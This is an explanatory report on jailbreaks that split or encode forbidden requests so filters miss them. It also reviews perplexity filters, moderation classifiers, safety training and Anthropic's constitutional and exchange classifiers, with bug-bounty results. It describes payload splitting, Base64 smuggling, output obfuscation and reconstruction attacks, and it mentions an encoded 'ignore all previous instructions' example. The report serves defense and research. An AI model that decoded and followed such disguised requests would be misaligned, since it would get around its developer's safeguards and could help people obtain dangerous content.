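# Defenses against payload-splitting and token-smuggling jailbreaks in deployed language models

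## What are payload splitting and token smuggling, and why do they get past safeguards?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Payload splitting and token smuggling are jailbreaks that rely on disguise. In payload splitting, the user cuts a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and tells the model to join them and answer the result. In token smuggling, the user hides the forbidden words in code, a cipher or odd spellings that the model can decode but a filter may not. (Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides text.) Both techniques became widely known in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and both persist. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a form of payload splitting, which it calls a reconstruction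 attack, that got past an earlier generation of filters at Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

### The layers around a deployed model

After a model learns language from an enormous body of text (pretraining), its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests (safety training). Filters outside the model add further protection. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Some filters are simple rules, such as lists of banned words. Others are classifiers, models that score how likely a text is to be harmful. If the score is too high, the user receives a stock refusal.

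Large developers now combine these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, classifiers that run across the whole system, and "offline detection", which looks for abuse outside the live conversation.

A jailbreak has to get past every layer of defense. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, gives two conditions for success: the filter must return "allow", and a judge who reads the model's answer must find that it meets the harmful goal. A disguise that gets past the filter still fails if the model refuses, or can't make sense of the request and replies with nonsense. The attacker therefore needs a disguise that the filter misses but the model can still interpret.

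### Both disguises, applied to a cake

Suppose a developer forbids questions about baking cakes, and an input filter blocks every prompt containing the word "bake" or "cake". The filter would block the plain question "How do I bake a cake?"

To split the payload, the user defines three pieces of text: a is "How do I ba", b is "ke a ca", and c is "ke?". The user asks the model to join a, b and c and answer the resulting question. Neither banned word appears in the prompt, so the filter lets it through. The model then joins the pieces into the original question and writes out a recipe.

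To smuggle tokens, the user might encode the question in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The question becomes SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBhIGNha2U/, which matches nothing on the list, but a model that learned Base64 during pretraining can still read it. Cruder versions swap a letter for a digit ("c4ke") or leave part of a word for the model to fill in. A good classifier would catch "c4ke", so the trick is harder than the word list makes it look, but the weakness remains wherever the model can read something that the filter cannot.

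### Where the terms came from

Payload splitting comes from computer security. Malware writers had long split a harmful program (the payload) into parts that would not individually set off a virus scanner, and had rewritten code to avoid the patterns scanners look for. In February 2023, *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li et al., 2023) applied both techniques to language models. The paper observed that models trained to follow instructions behave somewhat like computers: they can join strings of text, store values in variables, carry out steps in order and branch on a condition. In one harmless demonstration, the researchers stored "Write a Twitter thread" in one variable and " on inflation" in another, and ChatGPT joined the two and wrote the thread.

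Nearly all the disguised requests that Kang and colleagues tried on OpenAI's models got past the company's then-current defenses, and modified versions still worked after OpenAI had patched many of the specific prompts. But the test covered only 25 requests in five categories, and in two of those categories (scams and fake product promotion) OpenAI's filters let every request through undisguised. Only about half of the 25 could show whether a disguise made any difference.

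The term "token smuggling" came from hobbyists. Schulhoff's *Obfuscation/Token Smuggling*, a page on the teaching site Learn Prompting, credits a 2023 Reddit post whose title included the phrase "smuggle illegal tokens to the backend". The press began using the term soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* used it to mean hiding a request behind a piece of code, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have patched the prompts about a week later.

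Writers use the two terms inconsistently. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, give token smuggling as another name for payload splitting, while Schulhoff calls token smuggling "roughly the same as obfuscation". The distinction is still useful because splitting a request and encoding it call for somewhat different countermeasures. A defender has to rejoin the pieces of a split request and decode an encoded one, and attackers can use both techniques at once.

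### Why the disguise works

The usual explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who call it mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers such varied text that a model picks up many skills nobody set out to teach it, such as reading Base64. Safety training covers far less, so the model may answer a harmful request in Base64 because it understands the request but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form.

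Their most telling evidence compares two OpenAI models. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in Base64, so the disguise did not work on it. GPT-4 was capable enough to follow them, and it did so with fewer safeguards than it applied to plain text. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix the problem, since any new skill may fall outside the model's safety training. Even in 2023, safety training did carry over to some disguises, though nobody could say in advance which. GPT-4 refused 84 percent of their test requests when they were written in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, and Claude v1.3 refused all of them.

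Likewise, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. But a filter has to run on a great many messages, nearly all of them innocent, and the cost gives developers a strong reason to keep it small.

Kang and colleagues argue more broadly that if prompts can work like programs, an input filter cannot always tell what a prompt will produce without running the model. This is because nobody can predict in general what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it. (*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats the attacks of Kang and colleagues as special cases of a broader limit on filtering.) The argument is true in the worst case but matters little for the examples above, because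 joining three strings is trivial and a filter about as capable as the model can do it too. It is still a good reason to check answers as well as prompts, since the model has already joined the strings by the time it has produced an answer.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation of mismatched generalization as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called it part of a "prominent hypothesis" and said the specific reasons for these failures were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes mismatched generalization as the starting point for tests of combined disguises.

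A rival explanation is "competing objectives," which Wei and colleagues also proposed, but for other jailbreaks. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Vaibhav Kumar, the student behind the GPT-4 prompts in the Vice story, said they worked because the model was trying to help with the code. Schulhoff similarly says that in payload splitting, the puzzle becomes the main task. A developer who adds disguised requests to the safety training can expect some improvement if the problem is a gap in coverage, but more examples may not be enough if the problem is a conflict built into the training objective. Both explanations could easily apply to the same prompt.

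### Who puts the pieces together

In payload splitting, the model assembles the forbidden question, which can be recovered in full from the prompt however scrambled it is. The answer is itself forbidden (a cake recipe, in the example), so an output filter can catch what the input filter missed. Attackers counter this with output obfuscation, where the prompt also tells the model to disguise its answer so that a filter applied only to the answer won't flag it. The prompt and answer together still contain everything needed to detect the request, which is why Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier, a model that scores the answer together with its prompt.

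In a decomposition attack, the user instead asks separate permissible questions and combines the answers outside the model. Someone who wants the forbidden cake might ask on Monday what baking powder does, on Wednesday how much flour balances three eggs, and on Friday at what temperature a sponge sets. No prompt asks how to bake a cake, and the full recipe appears only in the user's notes. Glukhov and colleagues called such questions "mosaic prompts".

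*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) formalizes the difference by defining two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary", such as a jailbreaker, scores 1 if the model's answer belongs to a set of outputs forbidden for that prompt, and 0 otherwise. An "inferential adversary" succeeds to the extent that the answers, taken together, leave them better informed about something they are not supposed to know. Someone running a decomposition attack can score 0 on every exchange and still piece together the forbidden information.

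An attack is still payload splitting if the user spreads the pieces of a request over several turns of one conversation and asks the model to join them at the end. A filter that reads the whole conversation can still find the request. Defending against a decomposition attack, however, would require a stateful monitor, which judges each request together with earlier ones, possibly from other conversations.

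### How researchers score a defense

The most common measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content, as judged by a stated rule. Lower is better. But a filter that blocks every message scores zero, so the attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests or answers that the defense blocks. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a service blocks 10,000 of every million harmless requests.

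Disguised requests make this trade-off harder than usual. Programmers join strings and paste encoded text into chatbots as part of ordinary work, so a rule against anything encoded would block much legitimate programming along with much token smuggling.

A filter's effect on speed, memory use and usefulness also matters. Wang and colleagues measure the extra delay and memory use that a filter adds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, also require that the user can still watch the answer appear as the model writes it. They acknowledge that the prototype they gave to human attackers prioritized robustness and refused substantially more than later versions, so its success against those attackers came with reduced usefulness.

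OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the added checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the new model handled difficult unsafe requests better and refused fewer difficult harmless ones. Improvement on both counts is better evidence than a higher refusal rate alone, because a model cannot achieve both just by refusing more.

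Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. A prompt that works 1 percent of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. If a system's true failure rate is α, and the judge flags a share t of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate will average tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time, but a judge that is 80 percent accurate on both produces measured rates of 60 and 46 percent. Disguises make judging harder because the answer may come back encoded and full of mistakes. For that reason,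 Wei and colleagues labeled every answer by hand and kept a separate category for unclear ones.

For the most serious risks, such as help with chemical weapons, a single leaked answer may matter less than a method that keeps working. Sharma and colleagues therefore test for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a domain. They reason that a novice would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

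Finally, it matters whether the attacker can respond to the defense. A static attack is fixed in advance and often taken from a published list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attempt after seeing what the defense blocks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses, most of which were originally reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Some of these defenses were built to stop prompt injection (instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads) rather than jailbreaks. The researchers also deliberately used ample computing power to test whether each defense could be broken at all, so the results don't show how much work an ordinary attacker would need.

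## How well do text filters, moderation classifiers and safety training stop disguised requests?

The earliest published filters against jailbreaks measured how closely a prompt resembled ordinary text and ignored its meaning. Such filters can detect encoded text, but they can also flag programmers' legitimate prompts, and they tend to miss split requests. Defenses do better when they act after the model has decoded the request, either because a filter checks the answer or because the model has been trained to refuse.

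### Perplexity filters

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single measure of how surprising the text is. For a text of t tokens x₁ … xₜ,

PPL = exp[ −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token has probability 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If half of them drop to 0.001, it rises to 100. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold.

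Researchers proposed these filters in 2023 against a different kind of jailbreak, in which a computer program adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model stops refusing. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 such prompts, and nearly 90 percent scored above 1,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded request in a standard set of harmful prompts. Their filter caught practically every gibberish suffix. When they made the program also aim for low perplexity, the attack soon stopped working.

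Those results depended on the suffixes being gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, which uses perplexity and prompt length, missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. Newer automated suffixes read naturally, and ordinary text-quality filters routinely miss them, according to *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly role-play and similar framings, and it flagged none.

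A split payload can pass a perplexity filter for two reasons. First, storing strings in variables and joining them is ordinary programming, so most of the tokens are fairly predictable. Second, perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so a few odd fragments raise it only slightly when the prompt is long. If 10 tokens in a 200-token prompt have probability 0.001 and the rest have 0.1, the perplexity is about 12.6, compared with 10 if every token had probability 0.1. Jain and colleagues also tested a version that scores ten tokens at a time, which would give those 10 tokens a perplexity of 1,000 if they were adjacent. This version helps less when the fragments are short and scattered.

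Wang and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on 100 harmful requests that an attack tool had split into pieces for the model to reassemble within one prompt. The filter flagged none of them.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) found in *Broken-Token* that perplexity did not clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones on three small models, even though encoded text seems easier to detect. One likely reason is that text can be strange as a whole but still predictable token by token, as in binary, where the next digit is always 0 or 1.

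Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, detect encoded prompts by counting characters per token. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has single tokens for common strings, including many whole words, but breaks unfamiliar strings into short pieces. A 613-character passage of English took 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or about 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. A threshold of between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the model, separated ordinary prompts from five kinds of encoding with about 99 percent accuracy. The method adds almost no computation, since the system has to divide the prompt into tokens anyway.

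It detects encoding, though, not harm. The test prompts were in English, and none of the seven datasets they came from was a collection of code, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how it would treat a programmer who pastes in an access key or an encoded image. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that perplexity filters could also produce many false positives, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally score high. Jain and colleagues found that even on general instructions, the filters they tested blocked 6 to 9 percent of harmless prompts on average. They considered that rate untenable for a real service and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defenses instead of rejecting them.

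That also seems the right use for character counting. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a set of filters for AI agents, shows why with pairs of example prompts. In one pair, both prompts ask the model to decode a Base64 string, but one string decodes to "Hello World" and the other to an order to ignore all previous instructions. A filter has to decode the strings to tell the two prompts apart.

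### Rewriting the prompt

A paraphrase filter has a second model restate the prompt, and the main model answers the restatement. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT as the paraphraser. On Vicuna, a small open model, the success rate of the gibberish-suffix attack fell from 79 percent to 5 percent, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Alpaca, which complied with 95 percent of harmful requests even without the suffix, it fell only from 96 percent to 88 percent. Paraphrasing removed the suffix, but refusing the request still depended on the model's own safety training.

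The outcome for a disguised request depends on how the paraphraser handles the odd-looking part. Given the split question about baking a cake, the paraphraser might join the pieces and write "How do I bake a cake?", which exposes the request to every later check. It might garble the pieces, so that the attack fails. Or it might write "Combine strings a, b and c, then answer the resulting question" and copy all three strings exactly, which leaves the request disguised. Base64 is more fragile because dropping a single character scrambles everything after it.

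Programmers with legitimate requests need their strings copied exactly, so a paraphraser that alters them will break working code. A paraphraser that can tell when to unpack strings can already do what a good classifier does. Even on ordinary instructions, Jain and colleagues measured a 10 to 15 percent drop in answer quality from paraphrasing.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes a filter that deletes Base64 and unusual characters, then translates the prompt into another language and back. Deleting a Base64 string stops a request hidden in it, but it also prevents users from getting help with Base64 strings.

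There is little direct evidence on disguised requests. The closest test used SmoothLLM, a defense that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the answers. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their 100 split requests, the attack success rate rose from 10 to 15 percent. Pratap and colleagues tested a method on fluent jailbreaks that paraphrases the prompt seven ways and takes a vote, and the average success rate across six models rose from 13.3 to 16 percent. Neither increase means much. In Pratap and colleagues' experiment, the average fell to 11.5 percent under the perplexity filter even though the filter flagged nothing, so the rate can evidently change by two or three points when a defense has no effect.

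Retokenization is a gentler intervention that keeps every character of the prompt but divides the text into smaller tokens, such as "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". It is meant to disrupt attacks that depend on a particular sequence of tokens. At the best setting, Jain and colleagues cut the success rate of gibberish suffixes on Vicuna from 79 to 52 percent. But the success rate of harmful requests with no attack rose from 6 to 11 percent, and they concluded that models are worse at refusing when text is split into unfamiliar tokens.

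This makes retokenization a poor defense against payload splitting and token smuggling. The Base64 string still decodes to the same question, and the fragments still combine into the original request. Retokenization also makes the whole prompt less like the text on which the model learned to refuse.

### Moderation classifiers

General moderation classifiers classify text by its meaning. Developers train them on examples of harmful and harmless text, usually across broad categories such as violence or fraud. Examples include OpenAI's moderation models, Meta's Llama Guard and the open-source WildGuard. Some newer classifiers, such as GuardReasoner (2025), write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The next section covers Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from a written list of rules.

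Two widely used classifiers miss almost all harmful requests written in cipher. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful requests in each of 19 disguises. Neither classifier blocked more than 2 of the 100 requests in any of the ciphers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether classifiers miss disguised requests because they fail to recover the harmful content or because they recover it and still return "safe". They trained a simple detector, called a linear probe, to recognize harmful requests from a classifier's internal activity on plain text, then applied it unchanged to the encoded versions. This method can easily give misleading results because the harmful and harmless prompts in the test set differ in length, and a probe can pick up on that alone. By an ordinary statistical test, 17 of the 19 disguises seemed readable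 to one of the classifiers. After a correction for length, only 6 did, and further checks removed more.

One clear case of the second kind of failure remained, in text with invisible characters inserted between the letters. In 7 or 8 out of 100 such prompts, the probe found the harmful content but the classifier let the prompt through. For genuine ciphers, the probe's results were inconclusive.

If a classifier recovers the disguised content but misjudges it, more training on verdicts should help. If it never recovers the content, that training won't help, and the developer needs a decoding step or a more capable classifier. Zhang and colleagues cite DecipherGuard, a 2025 system that decodes prompts before classifying them and fixes much of the problem. But a decoding step can only undo encodings that its designers anticipated or that the decoding model can recognize.

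Checking the model's answer avoids much of this difficulty, since the answer is usually in plain language. Even Glukhov and colleagues, who are otherwise skeptical of filters, concede that the output can still be filtered when an attacker uses payload splitting.

Wang and colleagues tested split requests on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving the same three classifiers either the prompt alone or both the prompt and the answer. They also tested SelfDefend, in which a second model judges the prompt. In one version, that model first works out what the user really wants.

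| Defense | Attack success, prompt only | Attack success, answer included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 10% | 9% |
| WildGuard | 8% | 6% |
| GuardReasoner | 8% | 3% |
| SelfDefend (works out intent) | 1% | not tested |

All three classifiers did better when given the model's answer, but the test had only 100 requests, so each percentage point represents one request. The model also resisted 90 percent of the attacks without a filter, which left little room for a defense to improve on that. Still, the SelfDefend result suggests that an input filter can handle a split request if it reconstructs the request before judging it.

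SelfDefend also blocked comparatively many harmless prompts. Its simpler version, which doesn't identify a prompt's intent, blocked 22 percent of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful. Classifiers that read the model's answers made this mistake less often, but they add delay because the model has to write something first.

Obfuscation can also defeat output filters, since a classifier that cannot decode Base64 will do no better on an encoded answer than on an encoded prompt. Glukhov and colleagues proved that no output filter can be complete, as a later section explains. A service can run both input and output filters, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of whole systems in which at least one filter caught nearly every jailbreak tested.

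### Safety training on disguised requests

The remaining option is to teach the main model to refuse disguised requests. A developer automatically encodes or splits harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them. The training data also needs harmless requests disguised the same way and paired with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse anything in Base64. Jain and colleagues found a more general version of this problem when a model fine-tuned only on refusals soon refused everything.

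Safety training builds the safeguard into the model itself, so the safeguard can decode any disguised request that the model can. But the model may not learn to refuse requests in disguises absent from its training. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found little sign of such transfer. They mixed harmful prompts written by people, paired with refusals, into the training of a small open model. Its compliance with plain harmful requests fell by only 1 to 6 percentage points, and attacks using gibberish suffixes still succeeded at least 95 percent of the time.

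*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models use shared machinery to produce many types of harmful answer. Researchers removed selected weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. With Base64 requests, the share of answers that scored as clearly harmful fell from 21 to 2 percent in the smaller model and from 18 to 3 percent in the larger. Removing weights is not safety training, but the result suggests that a developer can suppress harmful answers without anticipating every form of the question. A low score can also mean that a model failed to decode the request. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 at all, so a test would have found it perfectly safe against that disguise.

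*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the largest recent test of current models. It applied six fixed disguises to 7,826 harmful requests, for 46,956 attempts on each of two Anthropic models. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five other AI models judged the answer harmful. The disguises succeeded 80 times against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17 percent) and 17 times against Fable 5 (0.04 percent). An adaptive attack, in which another model searches through a tree of possible prompts and keeps the promising ones, succeeded on 8.5 percent of the same requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent against Fable 5.

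The six disguises include payload splitting, Base64 and character ciphers, but also role-play, a fake encyclopedia article and a set of leading examples. Franco reports only the pooled total, so the success rate for payload splitting is unknown, but it is at most 1.0 percent against Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent against Fable 5. The Opus 4.8 limit assumes that all 80 successes came from the 7,826 attempts that used payload splitting.

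The same arithmetic makes the comparison with tree search fairer. The static figure is the success rate of single tries, while the adaptive figure is the success rate of whole searches, each of which can try many prompts. If each of the 80 successes involved a different request, the six disguises together succeeded on 1.0 percent of requests, compared with 8.5 percent for the search. This reduces the gap from about fiftyfold to about eightfold, which is still large.

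These rates are probably somewhat low, because the panel reviewed only answers that a first automated judge had flagged. A more important limitation is that each disguise was a fixed template, applied once. Published templates are also the easiest disguises to train against, because a developer can generate thousands of examples from each.

Franco credits "modern safety training" with closing these holes. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, since it treated the models as black boxes and did not compare versions with and without the training. The resistance would be a marked change from 2023, when GPT-4 would often follow requests in Base64, but other causes could have contributed. For example, in the two attack families used to compare all the models, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44 percent of prompts, and an empty response can never count as harmful. The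 study also did not measure how often the models refused harmless encoded requests, a possible drawback of this resistance.

Developers cannot assume that a model's resistance to disguised requests will carry over to the next version. Franco did not test the disguises on Fable 5.1. One-shot persuasion, where the attacker gives the model a plausible-sounding reason to help, succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6 percent against Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 test used a stronger attacking model, which may explain part of the increase but probably not all of it, since the success rate on child-safety requests under tree search fell by almost half.

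## How do Anthropic's constitutional classifiers work, and how have they held up?

Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers to back up its models' own refusals on the most dangerous subjects, because those refusals can weaken from one version to the next. The classifiers cover a few narrow domains, such as chemical and biological weapons. Attackers got through the generation Anthropic described in early 2025 by splitting requests and disguising answers. Anthropic designed the next generation, which it described in January 2026, largely in response.

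### The 2025 system

The classifiers take their name from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what they should block and allow. A constitution for chemical weapons might restrict instructions for purifying certain chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential because without them the classifiers block too much.

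A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. Another process prompts a model to invent new attacks, including multi-turn ones. When a new way of disguising requests appears, the developer can add it to this process and retrain the classifiers.

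The input classifier reads only the prompt. It learns to block harmful requests, as well as prompts that set up a code or ask for an answer that would make no sense without the prompt. The output classifier depends on this protection because it reads only the answer.

After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer midway. By the end of training, the estimate at token T is the highest score so far:

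p(harmful | x₁ … x_T) = max σ(z_s), over all s ≤ T

Here z_s is the classifier's raw score at token s, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The running maximum suits live use because the system cannot reverse a decision to stop.

### Three tests of the 2025 system

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by the company's estimate, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success exploited a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. But the prototype had a high refusal rate, so this result is a poor guide to how well a usable service could resist jailbreaks.

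Sharma and colleagues then tested a more practical version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate was 86 percent without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 percent. The rise in refusals, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

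Those 10,000 attacks were static, but participants in a public demonstration from February 3 to 10, 2025, could adapt theirs. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with what Anthropic considered a borderline case. The most successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get answers past the output classifier and substituting harmless words for the names of dangerous chemicals.

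An automated grader told the participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker might have more than a week.

### The gap between prompt and answer

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers scattering a request through a long, harmless text, such as a collection of code, and telling the model to reassemble it. These reconstruction attacks got past the input classifier.

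Output obfuscation got past the output classifier. In the cake example, the user might tell the model to call flour "sand" and the oven "the cave". The answer then doesn't look like a recipe, and the substitutions are defined in the prompt, which isn't part of the output classifier's input. Anthropic's testers did much the same by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The input classifier's training against coded communication was supposed to cover this gap, but evidently didn't always.

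Such disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The model normally got 74.2 percent right, but it got 32.3 percent and 49 percent under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. Guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent, so the first attack removed about 85 percent of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

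Cunningham and colleagues find the spread worrying. If two disguises differ this much in how far they degrade the model's performance, an attacker who keeps searching can probably find one that degrades it less. Neither disguise used a code defined only in the prompt, so the effect of that kind of disguise on performance is unknown. Multiple-choice accuracy is also only a rough guide to how well a model could explain a long procedure in disguised text, where a mistake at any step can spoil the result.

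### The 2026 redesign

Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer alongside the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. In the beach game, it would have both the coded recipe and the key. It can also catch a split request that it missed in the prompt, because the model often starts its answer by putting the pieces back together, and the result tends to resemble ciphers the classifier already recognizes. This required no special training, as the researchers simply applied their usual input classifier to the answer too.

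This design used 50 percent more computing power than the earlier pair. To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10 percent of traffic to a larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier leads only to another check, so it can be set to flag more traffic. With newer models and better engineering, the cascade used less than a fifth as much computing power as the exchange classifier alone.

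The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, the kind of simple detector that Zhang and colleagues used to look for harmful content inside moderation classifiers. As the guarded model processes each token, it produces many numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

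Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to rate that sentence as 50 percent likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm, and weight the error at each position t by

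w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a constant they set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe pays almost nothing for rating a harmless opening as harmless, even if the answer later turns harmful, and pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

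z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than either alone on about 7,000 saved exchanges from human testers, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

The probe is especially appealing against disguised requests because a model that answers an encoded question must have decoded it in some form, and the probe reads the activations in which that happens. But the probe may still not recognize the decoded content. Zhang and colleagues got inconclusive results when they tried probes on ciphers, and Cunningham and colleagues do not break down their probe results by type of disguise.

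The classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so it can't catch any that the probe misses. Anthropic set a low threshold for passing exchanges on. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, roughly 100 times the share that the whole system flagged.

### How much better is the redesign?

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four systems, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. It counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got a system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. In the table, computation is relative to the rebuilt 2025 design, and the refusal rate is the share of live requests blocked.

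| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

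The discovery rate fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per 100,000 attempts between the top and bottom rows, but the counts are small, with only one vulnerability in the bottom row's 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, testers would have found about 3.7 on average, and they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The case for exchange classifiers is stronger if the three newer systems are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and if they were no better than the old design, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in 20. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but one persistent tester may account for thousands of them.

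The tests also differed in ways that could have skewed the results in either direction. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with grading guides. These changes should have helped attackers. Anthropic also stopped deducting attempts from a limited credit, which may have encouraged casual attempts and so lowered the discovery rate. The guarded models differed too, though Cunningham and colleagues argue this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

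More seriously, a bounty can miss jailbreaks that determined experts would find. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants also found no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours, but that result has the same limitation.

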